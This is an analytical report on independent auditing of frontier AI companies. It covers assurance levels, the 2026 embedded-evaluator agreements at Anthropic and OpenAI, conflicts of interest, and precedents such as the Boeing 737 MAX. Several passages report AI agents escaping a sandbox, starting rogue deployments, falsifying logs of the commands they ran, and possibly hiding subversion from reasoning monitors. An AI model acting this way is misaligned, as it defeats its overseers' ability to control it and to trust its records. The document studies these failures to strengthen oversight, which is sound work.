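At AAL-1, or limited assurance, auditors examine one AI system, usually for a few weeks. They send tasks to several versions of the model, read its step-by-step reasoning, and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. They also read some internal documents about the system and ask a few key staff who makes which decisions. They rely on the company's word for almost everything else, including how it trained the model. They would typically conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They could not say whether staff follow the documents, whether the company has other models, or whether a more skilful tester would have got this one to do more.

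An AAL-2 audit (moderate assurance) takes months and extends to the company's wider practices. Auditors get partial access to the models' internals. They also get samples of training logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, unredacted safety cases and details of past incidents, and interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. They repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one people are using. Their conclusions, for example that the company followed its own release rules for a particular model, rest mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. They should catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but they could miss a training run that the company had left out of its records.

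An AAL-3 (high assurance) audit lasts for years and covers all of the company's activities. Auditors have full access to the models and training data, can examine any decision, and continuously see internal communications about safety and security. They also use compute accounting, which tracks what the company's AI chips are doing, so that they can rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. The conclusions depend on assuming, without verifying, that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the several auditors is honest and competent. Someone who believed the company would exploit any chance to cheat still wouldn't rely on such an audit when the stakes were very high.

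AAL-4, or very high assurance, is meant to satisfy that sceptic. Several independently chosen teams inspect sites without warning, verify the hardware, and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Whistleblowers can earn bounties for revealing hidden computing power. The auditors give the company's statements almost no weight, and can vouch for its compliance even if it has been trying to deceive them. A method of evasion that no expert had thought of, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography, could still defeat them.

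An AAL-1 audit of OpenAI in the spring of 2026 would have missed the trouble because it would have covered only one model and its documentation. AAL-2 auditors might have found that monitors did not cover the cybersecurity evaluations, but only if their sample included those evaluations. AAL-3 auditors who could read internal safety messages would probably have seen the reports of agents on the open internet in late May.

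A certificate for a development programme is a claim about all of a company's work. AAL-2 auditors have to assume that the parts they did not sample resemble the parts they did, so a certificate based on their audit should state that assumption explicitly.

### Why the top two levels are out of reach

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they judged that auditors could already carry out AAL-1 and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They thought that with prompt investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain.

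One obstacle is compute accounting. An auditor who wants to rule out a hidden training run needs a trustworthy record of what every relevant chip was doing, and such records are hard to produce. Another obstacle is testing sensitive models in a secure environment, where auditors cannot copy the model and the company cannot watch the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried out software for this, but only on small systems not in commercial use. The organisational obstacle may be just as large, because a company would have to open everything it does to several outside teams for years.

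The same proposal gives rough cost estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. These sums are small for a frontier company, so money alone does not explain why deeper audits are rare.

### What an international agreement would add

Auditors of a company usually know where its computers are. A government that wanted to break an agreement with another government could put a secret project somewhere else, so inspectors would have to find the chips before they could check what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worked through how countries could check on one another. Their methods fit together as follows:

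1. Locate the chips. Inspectors follow them from the factory, count them in declared data centres and install cameras. Future chips could report their own location, based on how long they take to respond to servers around the world, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the answer.
2. Account for their use. Each data centre keeps a register of its jobs, and inspectors repeat a sample of them on computers that both sides trust.
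3. Check the model. Inspectors confirm that the model they test is the same one that the country is training or using.
4. Watch every copy. Strong security keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from leaving the data centre, and inspectors monitor what happens inside.

The second step ends with inspectors judging whether the computing time they cannot explain could hide a forbidden training run. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so if inspectors verify 95% of them, 360,000 remain unexplained. A forbidden run that needed a million chip-hours would not fit into that gap, but the government could spread it over three months or three such sites. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unexplained time across the whole country, which gets harder as methods of linking distant data centres improve.

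Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might allow dangerous development only under an internationally approved safety case. They worked mainly with limits on the size of training runs because they thought the science of AI safety was too immature to rely on safety cases. The invented company's claim tree illustrates the difficulty. Inspectors could confirm that each training job matched its declared description and that the company was running the approved monitor. But the tree also assumes that an agent can be stopped in less time than it would take to cause severe harm, and inspectors could not confirm that with any hardware check.

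In 2024, most of the technical methods still needed years of development. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology, and that interviews and whistleblower programmes have a strong record and can support many kinds of claim. A domestic certifier could use all of these immediately, but some of the arrangements that companies made in 2026 are most restrictive about interviews.

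### The arrangements of 2026

The first of these arrangements was for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

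The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the report. They could also withdraw silently at any point before approving those facts. If a fifth company had joined and then left because the findings looked bad, readers might not have known. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies affected its decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

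METR did not have that editorial freedom in the next evaluation. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve what METR published (METR, 2026).

Freedom to publish matters most when an assessor disagrees with the company. In a review published on 8 May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the results were weak evidence about risk because of the sample size, the wording of the questions and other problems. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have seen these criticisms.

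Anthropic went much further in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company computers, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except on a few excluded subjects. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest and needs the company's approval to publish.

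OpenAI's four agreements of 16 November are narrower, and their terms differ by assessor. Besides Apollo Research and METR, the company chose Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI models, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

| Arrangement | Scope | Outside staff | Duration | Systems seen | Talking to employees | Control over publication |
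|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's May risk report | Rogue deployments inside four companies | — | Assessment window of one month | Most capable internal models, and facts about their use and monitoring | — | Companies cleared non-public facts but could not veto the report |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | 6 | — | Much the same as Anthropic's risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | As with a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | No veto; redactions in narrow, agreed categories, which METR may dispute in public |
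| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly resist their developers, and whether anyone would notice | 6 | 4 months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Approved staff only, unless Apollo first involves OpenAI | OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misconduct in the largest reinforcement learning run, and a separate test of monitoring | — | — | Saved versions of the model, with training, test and monitoring records | — | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
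| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | — | — | Models and safety documents that OpenAI has approved | Approved researchers only | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs from inside the model | — | — | Internal models and systems | — | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

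A dash marks a detail missing from METR's summary of its report or from the Reuters, ITPro and Mother Jones accounts of the other agreements.

The Anthropic arrangement is closest to AAL-3 in how freely assessors can ask questions, but it lacks AAL-3's full view of the models. Excluding model architecture could matter for safety as well as for trade secrets. If a new design let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down, monitors that read its reasoning would become less reliable, and METR might have to accept Anthropic's assurance that no such design was in use.

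OpenAI's agreements are closer to a set of separate AAL-2 investigations. As ITPro summarises them, they concentrate on what models are inclined to do and whether anyone would detect it, which are the conduct and monitoring claims in the claim tree. None of the four assessments centres on whether sandboxes contain models or how quickly staff stop a run, and both safeguards failed in September. A certifier could use the results as evidence for the conduct and monitoring branches, but would have to examine the other two itself.

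### The dispute over "employee-like access"

On 12 September, after Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and said they would have "employee-like access". When OpenAI announced its agreements two months later, many safety researchers said the terms fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed free to speak to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (NPR, via Boise State Public Radio).

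For example, under Apollo's terms, OpenAI gives Apollo a list of approved employees. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Under these terms, an employee who noticed forbidden internet access in May but was not on the list could not have told the assessors privately, and might well have kept quiet.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident until the company dismissed him. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was now quietly abandoning. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees, rather than a contract for one specific job.

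OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. It expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the safety claims being examined.

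Ahmad's description may be accurate, but it does not answer the criticism. Assessors with deep access to chosen systems can better check the claims they are given, but informal conversations and internal messages would help them find out what else they should be checking. Most employees can talk to a colleague without first telling management, so on this point OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Mowshowitz reaches a similar verdict, although he considers the assessors well chosen and welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to make them. He also notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed with the US government in September.

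There is a reasonable argument for starting gradually, because six newcomers with an employee's access could leak secrets, deliberately or by accident, and a company may want to see how a small pilot goes. That would justify calling the pilot limited and setting dates for widening it.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will test four statements about subversion rather than judge whether OpenAI is safe in general. Subversion here means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions or getting round their safeguards. This kind of design is useful to a certifier because each statement could go directly into a safety case, but it is only as good as the evidence that could prove each statement wrong. The examples of such evidence in the right-hand column below are illustrative and are not Apollo's own criteria.

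| Claim | What would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls | A training task that paid a higher reward for evading a safeguard, followed by more evasion |
| Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion | One repeatable test in which the model secretly disables a safeguard |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One confirmed attempt in the records of employees' sessions |
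| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | A model that subverts a control while its written reasoning looks innocent |

As with stress tests, finding a counterexample would prove much more than failing to find one. If Apollo reads 2% of the internal sessions and finds nothing, the third claim remains unresolved for the other 98%, unless the sample was random and attempts are common enough to appear in it.

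The third claim also depends on the fourth. If models can plan subversion without revealing it, a search of their recorded reasoning would find nothing whether or not they had tried it. Apollo should therefore establish how reliable detection is before taking much reassurance from a search that finds nothing.

Readers might disagree about whether OpenAI's long-running model committed subversion or was just excessively persistent when it worked its way out of its sandbox. Apollo and OpenAI should therefore agree on a definition of subversion before they see the evidence.

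Apollo will publish two reports. One will cover the first claim, on training incentives. The other will cover the remaining three, on tests, internal deployment and detectability. Both will describe Apollo's methods and limitations, including questions it could not assess.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects the conclusion and readers' ability to judge it. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

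The rule on conversations sensibly guards against errors in one person's memory. But it also gives the company considerable control over evidence that exists only in people's memories, such as whether managers discouraged somebody from stopping a run. A certifier could require corroboration without requiring the company's signature, for example by accepting accounts from two people who had not discussed the matter.

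### METR's October proposal

According to Reuters, METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff, let assessors publish promptly, and disclose any limits on access and any redactions. Its proposal for alignment assessments, also from October, outlines how outsiders could work out the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. Mother Jones reports that METR wrote that assessors running their own experiments on unreleased models would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's tools for simulating tasks.

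Access to the training code would let assessors run their own training experiments. Suppose they suspect that a model hides its mistakes because an automated grader rewarded it for looking successful. They can show that it hides mistakes using only the finished model and the records. To test whether the reward is the cause, they can use the code to train a small model without that reward and see whether the behaviour disappears.

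OpenAI said in a footnote to its November announcement that METR's work would be "less expansive" than this proposal. The assessment covers a single training run, within which METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. METR can sample saved versions of the model, records of training and tests, and alerts about misconduct. The list does not include training code or simulation tools, although OpenAI says in general terms that assessors may receive source code if their work needs it. The assessment is also subject to "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements", which the announcement does not define.

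A certifier would need to look at least briefly at every training run to choose which ones deserve a full assessment. Assessing only the largest run is a defensible way to use scarce staff, because that run probably produces the most capable model. But in 2026, this approach might have led assessors to overlook the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Six days on site

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how quickly even well-informed assessors run out of time. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had planned for two days, at the end of July. It invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear up questions about the data and run more experiments, and again on 15 and 16 August,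 when it gave them fuller records.

The investigators first thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out work to hundreds of others. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, they might have published a mistaken account of how the agents organised themselves.

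They had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, along with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. To read every transcript during a six-day visit, three people would each have had to read about 72 a day. They therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses were frequently wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing important details.

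The records were not entirely trustworthy, because the agents under investigation had learned to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The investigators found this kind of falsification, all of it small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An assessor who relies on logs therefore needs at least one set that the models cannot alter, such as network records kept on a separate system.

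People can check AI readers by rereading a sample of their work, but a small sample can miss many errors. Suppose AI readers dismiss 1,300 transcripts as harmless, and an expert rereads 100 of them at random and agrees every time. By the rule for clean records, this rules out only error rates above about 3%, so nearly 40 important transcripts could still be among those dismissed. If the AI readers and the agents under investigation run on similar models, they may also share blind spots, so the certifier should try readers built by a different company.

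OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July. The investigators did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its planned repairs. They could explain in detail what the agents did, but had little opportunity to find out why training had produced this behaviour. METR has since called for independent investigations of these causes. The Decoder reports that such investigations would require assessors to run every model involved, recreate the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. In the most thorough investigations, assessors would also remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changed.

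The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and they wrote that this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions. They still stood by their conclusions. They also praised OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was under way, and the praise was deserved because the fuller records improved the report. But a certifier with a legal right to the records would not have had to weigh its findings against its chances of another invitation.

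The investigation also suggests that deep audits will cost more than Brundage and colleagues estimated. The three investigators spent six days on site investigating a single incident and used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which OpenAI supplied free. That amount alone falls within the range Brundage and colleagues gave for a complete AAL-1 audit.

A longer stay would help less if there were still only a few assessors. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, an executive at the security company Suzu Labs, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He expects METR's team at Anthropic to use most of its capacity just keeping up with the documents. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, but Krell replies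 that those banks have whole teams of examiners and procedures refined over decades.

He is probably right that six people cannot cover everything, and his criticism applies equally to Apollo's six at OpenAI. Teams that small can still do valuable work if they choose what to examine and report what they left out. A certificate for a whole programme would need many more people, or automated checks that the assessors control, so that their staff could concentrate on results that look odd.

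### What confidentiality protects

Companies have good reasons to keep some things from the public. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards. Detailed security documents would help an attacker, and a model's answers about nuclear or biological weapons could be dangerous. Privacy law protects customers' data, and export controls may prevent a company from showing some information to foreign nationals. Training methods and model designs are commercially valuable, and an assessor who works for several developers could accidentally carry ideas from one to another.

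Most of these are reasons to control how assessors see the material. Companies negotiating a merger already let small "clean teams" study each other's secrets, provided team members take no part in decisions where that knowledge would give one side an unfair advantage. AI assessors could likewise work on the company's premises and computers, divide the most sensitive subjects among themselves, and accept legal penalties for leaks. Customer records seldom need to leave the company, because an assessor can ask how many sessions contained a certain kind of misconduct without learning who the customers were.

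The hard cases are facts that are both commercially valuable and relevant to risk. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that such facts cause many of the disputes over redactions. For instance, the amount of computing power used in a training run would interest a competitor and help outsiders judge how capable the model might be.

OpenAI and the August investigators reached a workable compromise in one such dispute. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI would allow only 30 in the public version because it considered the rest valuable intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase with special brackets. Readers could still follow the argument, but they had to trust the paraphrases because they could not see the original wording.

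That published report also included a statement that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the text said so. Such a statement is much more informative than blacked-out text, but its value depends on the assessor being free to refuse to make it. Under the August terms, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. Anthropic's terms with METR are better in this respect, because they fix in advance which categories of information can be redacted and let METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

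A certification scheme could tighten these rules. The company would have a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to request redactions and give a reason for each. If the assessors disagreed, an independent mediator with permission to see the material would decide. The published report would state how many redactions remained, what kind of information each one covered, and which conclusions depended on that information.

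The certifying body should receive the unredacted report. Brundage and colleagues recommend sharing full reports with company boards and, in some cases, regulators, while the public gets a summary. A company may reasonably withhold some facts from the public, but a certifier has no basis for relying on facts it cannot see. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. For example, if a company would not let assessors compare its list of monitored jobs with its computing records, the assessors would treat any job they could not check as unmonitored.

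## Who appoints, pays and checks the assessors

Assessors with excellent access may still soften their findings if the company they assess decides whether they can return. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote one of the state's new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want companies to let them in again. A certifier that used their reports would therefore depend partly on the company's goodwill.

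### What an assessor stands to lose

Even if fees that depend on the result are banned, an assessor can lose future work by publishing a harsh report, without anyone offering a bribe or breaking a rule. Suppose a company pays an assessor $1 million a year and would normally renew the contract for four more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that work by 40 percentage points, publishing it costs the assessor an expected $1.6 million, which is more than the current year's fee.

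Assessors who charge nothing can face the same pressure. METR has disclosed that its work on unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies, though it takes no other payment from them, according to NPR. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep AI companies willing to work with them. METR also used free credits from OpenAI to run AI readers from the same family of models as the Hugging Face attackers, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

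An assessor can have a further conflict of interest if it does other business with the developer. In mid-September Anthropic announced the field's first embedded evaluation partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not mention this possible conflict. Accenture may still do careful work, but if its report contains little criticism, readers will not know whether Anthropic's practices are good or Accenture wanted to protect its other contract.

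These conflicts are hard to avoid because the field is small. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Their budgets are also small. In 2024, donors working through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme, committed about $17 million to METR. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes AI auditing, had raised about $7.5 million when it launched in January 2026. METR's whole grant would have covered the model access, but not the salaries, for about 42 investigations like the one at OpenAI.

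Personal ties are common as well. METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the people they assess. A certifier that banned every such tie could end up with independent assessors who do not know what to look for. It would do better to make assessors disclose their ties and to keep anyone with close ties to a client off that client's assessment.

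### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has a well-documented case of a regulator letting a company approve much of its own work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new airliners, can authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. Boeing selected, paid and managed the employees who did this at the company, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of them.

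The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, one sensor gave false readings, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down.

Several official inquiries examined how the FAA had come to approve the design:

- The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but did not send the FAA certification documents describing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, while key certification engineers did not.
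- The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.
- The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the agency did not.

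The House committee also published results from a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

The FAA delegated work to Boeing's engineers because they understood the design better than its own engineers did. But this depended on them to report bad news about the company that controlled their careers. The FAA could have checked the riskiest work itself, but it did not know MCAS had become risky. A certifier that let OpenAI's own safety staff approve a safety case on its behalf would have the same problem. METR's staff are more independent than Boeing's representatives were, but they do not have a regulator's legal powers behind them.

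The FAA was also slow to withdraw its approval. In December 2018, after the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix about 15 more of the planes could crash over the fleet's lifetime. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later. Withdrawing a certificate is expensive for the company and embarrassing for whoever granted it, so an AI certifier should give the power to suspend certificates to people who did not take part in granting them.

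Congress kept delegation, but a law it passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the people manufacturers choose for this work and penalises managers who interfere with them.

### Reducing the company's influence

Reformers have proposed several ways to make AI assessors more independent, most of which have precedents in financial auditing.

| Remedy | How it would work | What it leaves unsolved |
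|---|---|---|
| Payment unrelated to findings | The contract fixes the fee before work starts | The assessor may want the next contract |
| Pooled fund and clearinghouse | Companies pay into a fund, and a neutral body chooses and pays each assessor | The company still controls everyday access |
| Public accreditation | A public body checks assessors' skills and independence before they start work | Accredited assessors can still do a poor job |
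| Limit on income from one client | An assessor may earn only a set share of its income from any one company | There may be too few frontier companies to spread the income |
| Inspection of assessors | A public inspector re-examines some finished assessments and punishes bad work | A bad certificate may do harm before the inspector finds the problem |

A fixed fee would work better with a fixed term. If the assessor in the earlier example had a five-year appointment that the company could not end early, a harsh report would no longer put $4 million of future work at risk. The assessor would still have to think about renewal in the fifth year, unless the rules required a change of assessor.

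#### A clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job, so companies would not choose their own. Caroline Siegel Singh, who co-wrote the proposal, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI auditing risks repeating the mistakes of the bond-rating business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled payment.

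Good evidence for this remedy comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which auditors were assigned at random to some factories, paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors became about 80% less likely to report that a factory met a pollution limit when it did not, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

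The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve without the rechecks. Rechecking a measurement of chimney smoke is also easier than rechecking a judgement about catastrophic risk. But an AI clearinghouse could recheck the measurable parts of an assessment, such as how much planted misconduct a monitor catches.

The proposal's main weakness is that participation would be voluntary, so a company that expected a bad report could stay out. A mandatory fund would not need to be large by the industry's standards. If five companies each paid $5 million a year, the fund would raise $25 million annually, more than METR's 2024 grant.

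#### Income limits and inspectors

Income limits have worked in accounting because large firms have many clients. Under the profession's international code of ethics, a firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed company for five years in a row must give up that audit. An AI assessor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%. If there were five frontier developers, as in the earlier risk budget, a specialist could not comply without grants or other work.

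The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is the main American model for inspecting auditors. Congress created it in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had in 2000 earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it. The board inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies every year, and other firms at least every three years. It can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. Compulsory fees, mostly from listed companies, fund the board, so a company cannot withhold its fee because it dislikes the findings.

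In about 46% of the audits that the board reviewed in 2023, inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors concentrate on risky ones. But poor work still seems to be common after two decades of inspections, even though inspectors are good at finding it.

An inspector of AI assessors could take a finished assessment, repeat some of its tests and ask why the assessors had dropped a worrying result. The inspector would need the same confidential records as the assessors. Combining inspections with a clearinghouse would probably work best, because the clearinghouse would prevent the company from choosing a lenient assessor and inspections would give the assessor a reason to be thorough.

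#### Assessors without developers' money

Government-funded research centres could do some of the assessments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using them in the US government's classified programme for assessing models' cyber abilities. The centres' agreements with their government sponsors restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers' fees. The centres would add an independent check to a programme in which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. However, a centre might still hesitate to criticise a model that its sponsor wanted to use.

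### AEF-1 and the September conditions

Evaluators have also tried to set terms they can all insist on. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It includes questions that evaluators answer publicly about their working conditions and conflicts of interest.

SecureBio's disclosure on its tests of OpenAI's Astra model shows how this helps readers. AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio got four even after narrowing its assessment. Readers of SecureBio's findings can see how rushed the work was, although the standard did not get SecureBio more time.

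On 18 September 2026, after several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, the forum published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set out five conditions:

1. **Independence.** Frontier companies should not own or govern their evaluators, or do other significant business with them. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and accept no reward that depends on their findings.
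2. **Several viewpoints.** Companies should embed more than one organisation and let them disclose disagreements with each other and with company staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies may request redactions only for a limited time and for a few reasons, such as security and privacy.
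4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue if their conclusions are unflattering.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other outsiders, and speak to relevant staff one to one.

Accenture's other work for Anthropic, if significant, appears to conflict with the first condition. OpenAI requires Apollo Research to involve the company before talking to unapproved employees, which conflicts with the fifth. Some signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from better funding and access, but the conditions would also restrict whom they could work for and what they could keep private.

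The fourth condition is the hardest for evaluators to meet alone. An evaluator can refuse a contingent fee, but it cannot guarantee its own income after a company ends the relationship. Such a guarantee would need something like a pooled fund, or donors willing to make long commitments. The conditions also have no legal force, and an evaluator that refuses to work without them may lose the job to one with lower standards.

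### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, about six weeks before it signed its agreements with outside assessors. By 1 October OpenAI had confirmed parting ways with three researchers over their handling of sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

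The researchers published their account on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Talking to METR was part of his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Balesni he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to the researchers' letter, quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

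In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it forgives mistakes made in good faith. It did not describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

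No independent inquiry has published findings on who is right. The two accounts could both be partly right, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Either way, the remaining staff cannot tell from OpenAI's public explanation which conversations with an assessor would put their jobs at risk. Wang likewise wrote that staff who work closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

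Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did sign an agreement with METR in November, but for narrower work than METR had proposed.

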